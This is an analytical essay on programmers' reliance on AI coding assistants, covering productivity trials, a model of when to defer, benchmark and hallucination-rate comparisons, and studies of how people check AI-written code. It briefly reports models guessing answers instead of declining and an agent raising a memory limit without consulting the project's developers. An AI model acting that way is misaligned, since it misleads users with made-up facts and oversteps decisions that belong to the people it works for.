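METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero, and METR considers the figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks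 on which METR forbade AI. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

The missing people and tasks were probably those for which AI helped most, so METR thinks the true speed-up was larger. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports this for the tasks. It estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. Developers may therefore have some sense of where AI helps, even if they misjudge how much.

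Developers can be unwilling to work without AI and still be confident in their own ability. One developer in the trial avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Both apparently still thought they could do the work but objected to the time and effort. Lee and Moray's subtraction leaves out time and effort, so it would not fully explain either developer's choice.

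METR concluded in a February report that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but did not settle on a figure. Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate of the gain in speed was three times. Their median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, perhaps because AI makes it easy to do extra tasks that matter little. METR doubts even these lower estimates. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents estimated a gain of tenfold or more on at least two of the questions about value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

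Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to avoid relying on people's impressions when estimating how much AI had increased researchers' output. The estimate started from a report by the AI company Anthropic that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers had spent half their time coding and AI sped up nothing else, a standard economic model implies that their total output rose by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa settled on about 2.5, but others at METR disagree with the assumptions and conclusion. The figure would be too high if AI writes longer code for the same job, or code that isn't much needed.

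In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared people using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Everyone in this pilot had AI, so the study didn't measure how much faster they were than they would have been without AI. The result suggests that a programmer's trust in an AI assistant can become outdated within a few model releases, and may then be too low.

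## When deferring to the assistant is justified

If an assistant is right more often than a programmer about some kind of question, the programmer will make fewer mistakes by following it than by following their own opinion, even when the two disagree. The programmer's doubts come from the same less reliable judgement, so a strong feeling that the assistant is mistaken is weak evidence that it is. Programmers already defer to other tools, such as compilers, in this way. Hardly anyone reads the processor instructions that a compiler produces from their code, because compilers make far fewer mistakes in this translation than people would.

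A programmer who cannot judge each answer can still tell from an assistant's track record alone that it is more likely to be right than they are. They can see how often its fixes keep working without being able to write them, although undiscovered faults may make the assistant look more reliable than it is.

Programmers are usually advised to judge each disagreement with the assistant on its merits. This only works better than always deferring if they are good enough at telling the assistant's good answers from its bad ones.

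### How good a programmer's judgement has to be

Let *p* be the probability that the programmer alone is right about a decision and *q* the probability that the assistant is. Suppose their errors are independent, so the assistant is no more likely to be wrong when the programmer is. With *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.9, 100 decisions divide up as follows:

| Who is right | Probability | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
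| Both | *pq* | 63 |
| Only the assistant | *q*(1 − *p*) | 27 |
| Only the programmer | *p*(1 − *q*) | 7 |
| Neither | (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) | 3 |

A programmer who always defers to the assistant gets 63 + 27 = 90 decisions right, and one who never defers gets 63 + 7 = 70. One who always knew when to defer would get 63 + 27 + 7 = 97.

The choice only matters in the 34 decisions where exactly one of them is right. Let *s* be the probability that the programmer picks the right side in those. Judging case by case then gets a share *pq* + *s*[*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)] of all decisions right. Always deferring gets *q*, which is the same as *pq* + *q*(1 − *p*). Judging case by case is therefore better only if

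*s* > *q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)]

In the example, the threshold is 27/34, or about 0.79, because someone who always sides with the assistant picks the right side in 27 of the 34 cases. A programmer who picks the right side 70% of the time gets about 87 decisions right, three fewer than by always deferring.

A better assistant raises the threshold. If *q* rises to 0.98, the assistant alone is right in 29.4 decisions out of 100 and the programmer alone in 1.4, so the threshold becomes 29.4/30.8, or about 0.95. Perfect judgement would now add only 1.4 correct decisions to the 98 that the programmer gets by deferring, compared with seven before. A programmer with an *s* of 0.85 did slightly better by judging for themselves with the old assistant, getting 92 right instead of 90. With the new one, they would do worse by judging for themselves, getting about 95 right instead of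 98, even though their judgement is as good as before.

Programmers can also apply the rule wrongly if they misjudge the assistant. Suppose the programmer with an *s* of 0.85 has missed most of the old assistant's faults and thinks it is right 97% of the time. They would put the threshold at 0.93 and always defer, even though their own judgement would have helped.

Total errors can rise even when the error rate falls, because a better assistant may also speed up the work. If the error rate drops from 10% to 2% but the programmer gets through 1,000 decisions in the time that 100 used to take, deferring on all of them lets through 20 errors instead of ten.

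### Switching when it is right and holding firm when it is wrong

The number *s* combines two abilities that a person may have to different degrees. Schemmer and colleagues proposed measuring them separately. In their method, a person answers a question, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer. Among cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, *relative AI reliance* is the share in which the person switches to the AI's answer. Among cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, *relative self-reliance* is the share in which the person keeps their own answer.

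Someone who always defers has a relative AI reliance of 27/27, or 100%, and a relative self-reliance of 0/7, or 0%. Someone who never defers has rates of 0% and 100%. The first person gets 90 decisions right and the second 70, but the rates don't show this difference because they take no account of how often each situation arises. With these values of *p* and *q*, raising relative AI reliance by one percentage point adds almost four times as many correct decisions as raising relative self-reliance by the same amount.

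Researchers do not agree on terms for these cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the measures, lists one scheme that calls a switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one "correct AI reliance" and another that calls it "beneficial over-reliance".

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment that did not involve programming, people overrode wrong AI advice about 40% of the time. A programmer who overrode the assistant in 40% of the seven cases would get 2.8 more decisions right. Also rejecting more than about a tenth of the assistant's 27 correct answers would cancel that gain.

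Explanations from the AI do not obviously improve this trade-off. In the same experiment, explanations raised appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but the results did not show that they helped people tell good advice from bad. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance, compared with explanations that only pointed to features of the case. Explanations with examples also lowered relative self-reliance by between 1% and 25%, compared with no explanation. The examples seem to have made people more willing to follow the AI whether or not it was right, which is an improvement if the AI is usually right.

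A programmer who defers to the assistant on all 100 decisions accepts its ten errors. The programmer would have decided better alone in seven of those cases, so these seven are over-reliance. Deferring every time is still the best policy if the programmer has no good way to tell those seven from the 27 in which the assistant is right and the programmer would have been wrong.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

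The programmer's and the assistant's errors can be correlated, because a hard problem is hard for both and a misleading comment in the code can fool both. If both are wrong in eight decisions out of 100 instead of three, while *p* and *q* stay the same, the assistant alone is right in 22 and the programmer alone in only two, so the threshold rises to 22/24, or about 0.92. This strengthens the case for deferring rather than judging personally. But even perfect judgement now gets only 92 decisions right, so the programmer has more to gain from a check that does not depend on either of them, such as asking the clinic's receptionist whether the appointments look correct.

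*Unequal harm.* In the example, always deferring produces ten errors and never deferring produces 30. If every error does the same harm, deferring is better however serious that harm is, so high stakes alone are no reason for programmers to prefer their own judgement. They should prefer it if the assistant's errors do more than three times as much harm as their own. That could be true in the booking case, where a bad rewrite might corrupt patients' appointments, while leaving the server alone would only keep the site down for longer. A backup of the database would remove much of the difference, because the developer could undo the damage.

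*Quick checks.* A programmer can often run a test instead of weighing up two opinions. In the earlier example, 98% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones pass the test. If the programmer uses the assistant's answer when it passes and their own when it fails, then with *q* = 0.9 they get about 95 of 100 decisions right, five more than by always deferring, without judging the code. With *q* = 0.98 the gain is only about half a decision in 100, which may still be worthwhile if the test takes seconds or a failure would be serious. The test has to be independent of the answer, because if the assistant writes both, the same misinterpretation of the task may affect both.

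The formula treats *p* as fixed, but a programmer who always defers may get worse at the work. If *p* falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.79 to 0.9, so deferring becomes easier to justify partly because the programmer has been deferring. The results wouldn't show this decline, since always deferring gets 90 decisions right whatever the programmer's ability. Each choice to defer can therefore be sensible even if together they leave the programmer less able to cope when the assistant fails.

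### How reliable assistants are on different tasks

An assistant's reliability varies so much between kinds of task that no single value of *q* describes it. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models independently, found in October that six different models each led at least one of the nine tests in its main index.

The best evidence about changes to real software comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark made by Cognition, which also sells a coding agent. It grades a change on whether a project's maintainer would accept it into the code. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), experienced open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, spending more than 40 hours on each. Artificial Analysis ran a version with 132 tasks. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest result in the comparison published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable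 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The 49.1% is an average score, not the share of the model's changes that maintainers would merge. Each attempt earns a weighted score for qualities such as correctness and design, but gets zero if it fails any essential check. Since no attempt can score above 100%, at least 49.1% of attempts must have passed all the essential checks. Some of the others may have come close to passing.

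The score also doesn't show whether the assistant is better than its user, because Cognition gives no comparable score for human programmers. Many would probably do worse in a project they had never seen. Even changes that maintainers had already accepted did not fully meet this standard. Cognition's audits often found subtle problems in them, and in one case an agent discovered a security vulnerability.

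Assistants do better when someone has specified what they want. Cognition contrasts its own tasks with one from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that an agent completes by typing commands. The instructions for that task describe the required program in detail, including how much faster it must run than an existing one. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Artificial Analysis's October results, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on a related test of scientific work, in which a task counts only if it passes every check.

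Success on easy tasks says little about hard ones. The figures in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) show this for two models, Cognition's SWE-2 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1:

| Test | SWE-2 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (older, easier) | 92.8% | 91.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 (newer, harder) | 27.3% | 55.8% |

A programmer who had used both models only for jobs like those in the older test would have had no reason to think either was much better. Scores also depend on how a test defines success. At its release in June, Anthropic's Fable 5 solved 80.3% of the tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, a test based on real software projects, but scored 29.3% on the original FrontierCode, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

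Agents now outperform specialists on some tasks. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark built from 48 published computer science papers. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, removed the code for each paper's main contribution and gave an agent five hours, without internet access, to write better code than the original. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the papers. These tasks suit an agent because it can run its code and measure the result, but it beat experts who were working on their own ideas.

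Anthropic said in June that Fable 5 had made a change across 50 million lines of code at the payments company Stripe in a day, and that a team would have needed over two months to do it by hand. This is a vendor's account of a customer's early testing, and it is better evidence of speed than of correctness. But a team that insisted on understanding every line would have lost most of the benefit.

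### When the assistant guesses

Programmers also ask assistants for facts, such as how a payment service responds when a card expires. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in which models answer 3,000 questions on a broad range of topics without tools. The company's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which a model guessed instead of declining to answer, counting only those it did not answer correctly.

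| Model | Hallucination rate | Month in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | November |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | October |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October |

The November figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and the October figures from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The Gemini models ran at high effort and the others at maximum effort, so the conditions differed.

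A rate of 59% means that the model wrongly answers 59% of the questions it can't answer correctly, not that 59% of its answers are wrong. Suppose two assistants each answer 67 questions out of 100 correctly, the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* in September. If the first wrongly answers 59% of the other 33 and declines the rest, it gives about 19 wrong answers, so about 77% of its answers are right. If the second wrongly answers only 4% of them, it gives about one wrong answer, so about 98% of its answers are right. A programmer has far better reason to defer to the second, even though both answer the same number of questions correctly.

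The questions are deliberately hard, and a coding agent can look up documentation or run a program to see what happens. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, it noted that an attempt that might not work can be useful in coding, whereas a model should never make up facts. The rates therefore matter most when a programmer asks a factual question and neither the programmer nor the assistant checks the answer.

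A new version of a model can be worse at some tasks than the one it replaces. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on one question-answering test in Artificial Analysis's coding index, because it was more likely to leave out key facts. A programmer who carried over their trust in the older model's explanations would have trusted the new model's too much.

### What the programmer may still know alone

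Cognition reports that models still have trouble inferring what a user intends, respecting unstated constraints and foreseeing the long-term consequences of a change. In some of these failures, the assistant misses something it could have found. For example, one FrontierCode check tests whether an agent asked to fix a bug in one part of the code also fixes the same bug in a similar part nearby. A better assistant will probably do that more often.

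Other knowledge may not be in the files. The booking developer might know that receptionists enter phone appointments in the clinic's local time, or that an earlier attempt to change the stored times went badly. A junior who joined last week may know no more about this than the assistant does, and would have to ask someone.

Local knowledge affects when to defer more than average accuracy suggests. Suppose half of a programmer's decisions are general technical questions, on which the assistant is right 98% of the time and the programmer 50%. The other half depend on local knowledge, and there the assistant is right 50% of the time and the programmer 95%. Over 100 decisions, a programmer who always defers gets 74 right, and one who never defers gets 72.5. A programmer who defers only on the technical questions gets 96.5 right. To do this, the programmer only has to recognise which kind of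 question each one is, without judging the assistant's answers on their merits.

Decisions often require both technical knowledge and knowledge of the project. *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (March 2025) describes an agent that ran out of memory while building a piece of software and raised the memory limit without asking why the build needed so much. Choosing a new limit is a technical matter, but the project's developers were better placed to know whether the amount was normal. Today's agents may be more likely to investigate, but they still need to find out what is normal for the project.

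When an assistant lacks information, programmers can often supply it and then defer. Some decisions about what the software should do are different, because they have no correct answer until somebody makes them. For example, it is up to a clinic whether patients should be able to see appointments they have cancelled, and greater programming skill doesn't give a human or an AI more authority to decide.

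An objection therefore deserves more weight when it rests on information the assistant did not have. The booking developer could reasonably set aside a vague sense that the server was the wrong place to convert times, but not the worry about existing appointments, because the assistant may have had no information about them.

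## How programmers accept and check the assistant's code

A programmer can stop a faulty change by objecting only if they think of the objection before accepting the code. The booking developer happened to worry about the existing appointments. A developer who did not think of them would have to find the problem by checking, and the easiest checks would miss it.

With a chat assistant, accepting code usually means pasting it in, running it and, if an error appears, asking for another version. With a coding agent, it may just mean leaving the finished work in place. In both cases, programmers may be tempted to stop checking as soon as the software seems to work. The booking developer might make a test appointment, see the site save it and stop there. That test would confirm that the site can save new appointments, but not that the old ones had kept their correct times, and they could still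 have moved by an hour.

### What people say they check

In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty analysed a mid-2025 survey of researchers who write code for their scientific work. Each respondent described one recent task they had used AI for and how they decided the output was acceptable. Almost all of the 506 usable accounts came from the United States, and most came from universities.

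| Check | Share of accounts mentioning it |
|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% |
| Inspecting its output | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Looking at a plot it produced | 16.2% |
| Domain knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulting documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Comparing the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asking another person | 2.0% |

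Some people probably left out steps they took for granted, since nobody can look at a plot without running the code that draws it. Professional developers may also rely more on tests and colleagues, because software companies usually have systems for both.

Running the code is a good check when any failure would be obvious. Of the 88 people who had used AI for debugging, 31 mentioned no check other than running the code, and many just wanted to see whether the error message had gone. But code that merges two tables of data can run without an error and still lose half the rows. One respondent, who tended to review code only after seeing that it worked, said, "I guess I am frequently running untested code".

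Respondents to the survey also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that they could do the task alone and that the AI could do it, a comparison the large industry surveys leave out. On average, people with less than about four years of programming experience rated the AI above themselves, and more experienced people rated themselves above the AI. Confidence in the AI was unrelated to experience, so the difference came from self-confidence.

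The beginners may have been right, especially since each person was describing a task they had chosen to use AI for. But they did not report more checks than experienced programmers, or noticeably different ones. People's confidence that they could evaluate the output was also unrelated to how many kinds of check they reported, but it rose with their confidence in the AI and in themselves.

### When observers call a decision biased

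People's own accounts leave out whatever they did without noticing. Zhou and colleagues watched 14 developers, half of them students, for an hour each as they worked on their own projects and thought aloud. The researchers divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, such as editing a line or writing a prompt, and judged whether each one showed a cognitive bias, a systematic departure from sound reasoning. They found bias in 48.8% of all actions and in 56.4% of the 808 actions that involved an assistant. For the remaining 1,205 actions, the share works out at 43.7%. (The paper's abstract gives 56.4% as the assistant's share of all biased actions, but by the paper's own counts that share is 46%.)

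The most common bias in actions involving an assistant was "instant gratification", or taking a quick result despite likely problems later. Suggester preference, the category that includes automation bias, came second. One of the ten participants who showed it was building a dashboard with Flask, a Python tool for making websites. This developer "did not want to deal with HTML", the language normally used to structure web pages, and asked ChatGPT for a solution entirely in Python. The developer pasted in the answer without reviewing it. When it failed, they switched to another assistant, Phind, and kept pasting in code until a version ran without errors, seven minutes after they had started.

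The developer clearly accepted the code with almost no scrutiny, but may not have been deferring to ChatGPT. They may have wanted to avoid a tedious job rather than believed that ChatGPT knew better. This may not have been a bad decision, since learning enough HTML could have taken much longer than seven minutes. The risk is that a dashboard can run without errors and still show the wrong figures.

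Zhou and colleagues' labels depend heavily on interpretation. To label an action "suggester preference", for example, they had to decide whether the developer had any evidence that the assistant would do better. Someone who has seen ChatGPT write hundreds of working functions has some evidence, even if they never mention it while thinking aloud. The researchers also cite the same developer's avoidance of HTML as an example of "self-preference", their term for overvaluing one's own judgement. Both labels could be right at different moments, but another team might easily have chosen differently. The researchers settled disagreements by discussion and do not report how often they agreed beforehand.

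The coders could see which actions involved an assistant, so their expectations may have widened the gap between 56.4% and 43.7%. Some of the categories, such as treating the AI as a person, hardly apply to work without an assistant. Developers may also turn to an assistant when they are tired or stuck, when their reasoning would be worse anyway.

We can learn even less about assistants from the overall rate of bias. Zhou and colleagues found bias in 47.1% of actions when they applied categories from a study of programmers working before these tools existed. That study had found bias in 45.7%. Because the categories label nearly half of what programmers do as biased, with or without AI, they are a poor guide to which decisions were bad.

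The "biased" label also did not predict which actions participants would reverse. They later undid or discarded 29.8% of the biased actions involving an assistant and 29.5% of all actions involving one. The figure for suggester preference was only 22%. Perhaps most of those suggestions were good, or perhaps an hour was too short for their faults to appear. The study is therefore useful for showing how people come to accept code they have not examined, but not how often they were wrong to do so.

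It also recorded the opposite mistake. After ChatGPT gave a faulty first answer, one participant dismissed a later, correct one, saying, "It seems like it's just providing the same thing again".

### An experiment with hidden defects

Researchers can more easily tell whether people accept code too readily if they already know the code is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted defects in the code. Their 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, all knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions, mostly for software a gym might use.

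The agent wrote its code directly into the file. The code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it contained a silent defect, which the supplied checks did not detect. In the last two it contained a visible failure: the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to make the supplied checks pass before handing in their work, but the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

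The researchers varied the order of the tasks and conditions between participants. Participants completed three tasks, saw how their solutions had done, and then completed three more with the conditions in the same order. One silent-defect task produced no usable result. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of the other 71 (39%).

| Function | Silent defect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 |
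| List who attended each class | Drops members who attended a second class | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's current status | Uses the first reading in the file, not the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Uses a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate class tags | Separates "HIIT" from "hiit" again when sorting | 6 of 12 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 |

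The results for the six planted defects ranged from 8% to 75%, so a different set could have produced a much higher or lower average. The hardest defect came from a single extra character, which changed "less than" to "less than or equal to" in a comparison of class times.

Participants had little sense of when they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect than when they had missed it, at 4.30 compared with 4.12 in the first round and 4.22 compared with 3.94 in the second.

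Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. But they gave the ratings after finishing, so finding a defect may have made them feel thorough. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they fixed the defect, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 where they did not, but some of the extra time must have gone on the fixing.

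Participants who rated their programming skill higher fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1%, and even advanced programmers only 57.1%. The trend is plausible, but its size is uncertain because only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Each participant faced two silent defects, so one more fix among the beginners would have raised their figure by about eight percentage points. Participants who had used AI agents more did no better than those who had used them less.

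### Where the checks went wrong

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in each task from their messages, test runs and edits. The 43 misses divide up as follows:

| How far the participant got | Misses |
|---|---|
| Ran only the supplied checks | 6 |
| Made a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Checked for a specific problem, but a different one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
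| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Participants went beyond the supplied checks in all but six of these misses, so laziness explains few of them. Their most common mistake was to run a check that could not have revealed the defect. In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, and a test with a cancelled charge would look fine. A charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero. To think of that test, the participant had to ask which requirement the code might have broken.

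Some participants left the checking to the agent. One copied in the instructions and "asked it to handle edge cases", meaning unusual inputs. Another ran tests that the agent had written, so the tests were not independent of the code. One participant did better. They noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, tried an input that did, and saw the code fail.

Under the definitions used here, many of these misses are over-reliance, because a single well-chosen example would have exposed the defect. It is harder to say whether they are also deference. One participant understood what the output should be "but not all of the implementation" and accepted the code after running the tests. This person may have trusted the agent's judgement over their own, or simply thought that passing tests were enough.

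The success rate rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second. Participants made additional checks about equally often in both rounds, but in the second they were better at recognising a defect when their checks turned up evidence of it. Practice may have helped, and the results they saw between rounds also gave some of them a strong hint. One concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". Participants' confidence barely changed, so seeing their mistakes improved their work but did not make them noticeably better at judging it.

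The researchers expected a visible failure to make participants more careful, but overall it made almost no difference. Participants fixed 38.9% of silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one. The timing may have mattered, however. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the defect came in the task right after the failure, but only one of 11 (9.1%) when a task with correct code came in between. One success could plausibly restore people's trust, but the 9.1% comes from only six people, and three more fixes would have raised it to 36%. Dissanayake and colleagues describe the result as suggestive, and it needs a larger experiment designed to test it.

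The experiment cannot show how often programmers accept faulty code in ordinary work, because the agent's first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks, far more often than a good assistant would be on functions this simple. If an assistant left a hidden defect in two of every 100 changes, and programmers missed 61% of those defects, they would accept about one faulty change for every 100 changes they reviewed.

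Programmers might miss a larger share of such rare defects, because they would have less reason to look. In interviews before the experiment, one regular AI user said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless". But participants had no stake in the imaginary gym, and one said the tasks felt too unimportant for much checking. All participants used the agent, so the experiment also cannot show whether they would have made fewer mistakes writing the functions themselves.

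### Early experiments on security and attention

In a 2022 experiment, Perry and colleagues gave 47 people programming tasks with security risks, such as encrypting a message. Some had an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex and the others worked without AI. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code overall, yet were more likely to believe that their code was secure. One participant trusted the assistant "to know more than I did". Within the assisted group, people who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts produced fewer vulnerabilities. They may also have been better programmers, so this does not prove that their caution was the reason.

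Other experiments from the same period were less alarming. In *Lost at C* (2022), Sandoval and colleagues asked 58 students to write a shopping-list program in C, a language in which small mistakes with memory can create security holes. Students with an assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without. In *A User-Centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023), Asare and colleagues found that their 25 participants wrote more secure solutions with Copilot on harder problems, but that Copilot made no difference on an easier one. The effect on security therefore seems to have varied with the task, even with the weak assistants of the time. These results are weak evidence of how secure an assistant's code is in 2026, but the misplaced confidence that Perry and colleagues found resembles what happened with the silent defects.

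In another early experiment, *How Readable Is Model-Generated Code?*, Al Madi (2022) tracked the eye movements of 21 programmers and found that they looked less at code from Copilot than at code written by people, although the two were about equally readable. This fits automation bias, but programmers who look less at code do not always check it less well. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded eye movements with smart glasses and could not reliably predict from them who would find a defect. The people who found it spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

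### Whether the next developer suffers

A fault that one programmer misses may still do little damage if a test, a reviewer or a later developer catches it. Code can also be correct but hard for others to change. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested for this problem in an experiment with 151 people, 95% of them professional developers.

In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java recipe website, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second phase, new developers each received one of these solutions at random and added another feature without AI. If assistance had made the code harder to maintain, the developers who received AI-assisted code should have struggled more than those who received the other solutions.

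AI-assisted code did not appear to be harder for other developers to build on. Developers who built on it took a median of 136 minutes, against 173 for those who built on code written without AI, although the difference was not statistically significant. Their finished code scored about the same (8.49 against 8.44) on CodeHealth, which rates how easy code is to maintain on a scale from 1 to 10. The score was about 0.1 higher when the first developer was a habitual AI user. CodeHealth is a product of CodeScene, the lead author's employer, but the completion times do not depend on it.

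This is good evidence against a large and immediate loss of maintainability, but it does not rule out a smaller one. Only 75 people completed the second phase, and the researchers had calculated that they needed 128 to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They estimated that the next developer would need anywhere from 45% less time to 32% more to work on code by habitual AI users. They also excluded solutions that failed the acceptance tests, so the experiment provides little evidence about code that plainly did not work.

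The participants used tools from late 2024, mostly Copilot and ChatGPT, and rarely handed over a whole task, though a few came close. One person who pushed the AI as far as possible added 10,788 lines of code, while nobody working without AI added more than 660. That solution had the second-highest CodeHealth score of the first phase, but a team would still have had far more code to maintain.

### What happened when a company doubled its output

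The agents that followed had a much larger effect on one software company's output. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague usually reviews before the team merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed records from 802 developers at the company between January 2024 and April 2026.

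Monthly pull requests per developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers compared developers' output before and after they started using AI, and with that of colleagues in the same month, and estimated that AI had multiplied output by about 1.5. The median change also got larger, which is evidence against developers simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. By the end of this period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

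Human review did not keep up with pull requests, which tripled in number while the number of reviewers rose by half, leaving each reviewer with about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The growing workload makes it less likely that a reviewer who approves a change without comment has read it carefully.

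Reviewers do not seem to have given AI-authored changes lighter review than other changes. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-authored ones were just as likely to get a human review and received about 9% more comments. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that across the repositories of 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers, changes with detectable AI use were less likely to get a human review, typically by about eight percentage points. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for these changes and to 46% for the others. Longer changes could explain part of that fall, and some of the other changes probably involved undetected AI use.

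The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly, even though people were reviewing a smaller share of the company's changes. It also did not rise for individual developers after they adopted AI. This is some of the best evidence that a team can accept a great deal of AI-written code without an obvious rise in failures. The tests and automated reviews may have caught most of the faults, or the code may have been about as good as what the developers had written before.

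### What reversion rates can miss

Teams revert a faulty change only if someone notices the fault, traces it to that change and decides that removing the change is the best remedy, which it often isn't. If the booking developer discovered that the old appointments had shifted by an hour, they would probably write a second change to correct the times, because reverting the server code would stop the site from saving new appointments. The clinic's reversion rate would then stay at zero despite the fault.

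A stable reversion rate can therefore hide a rise in faulty changes. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a month, ten of them faulty, and reverts three. With AI it makes 200 changes, 30 of them faulty, and reverts six, because reviewers catch a smaller share of the faults and developers patch more of those they find instead of reverting them. The reversion rate is 3% in both months, but the share of changes that are faulty has risen from 10% to 15%, and the number of faulty changes not reverted has risen from seven to 24.

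The company's records do not rule out something like this. He and colleagues estimate that by April 2026 AI use had multiplied each developer's total pull requests by 1.8, without their stricter correction for company-wide trends. Reverts rose by a factor of only 1.4, so their share fell even though the company was undoing more changes than before. Bug fixes rose by a factor of 2.6, but the records don't show whether developers were using AI to clear a backlog of old bugs or were repairing new ones.

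The researchers looked for repairs soon after each change. In the week or two after an AI-authored change, the programmer who made it was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature there. This is mildly reassuring, but this check would miss a repair by a colleague or a fault that appeared only months later, such as one triggered when the clocks changed.

He and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is reasonable for a company with generous AI budgets and many new projects. But a slow build-up of undiscovered faults, or a growing amount of working code that nobody on the team understands, could produce the same reversion rate.

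## What programmers fail to learn when the assistant does the work

The booking developer got the site working again with the assistant's help but learned nothing about time zones. How much programmers miss depends on which parts of the work they hand over, because they learn much more from some parts than from others.

### How fixing a bug teaches a programmer

Suppose the booking developer has no assistant. They suspect the web form, so they undo their colleague's change, but the site still fails. They look at one of the rejected requests and see that it gives a time without the time zone that the database requires. They add the clinic's current offset from universal time, and the site works until they try an appointment in July, which comes out an hour late. In fixing that, they learn that a time zone is a set of rules about when the clocks change, not a fixed number of hours.

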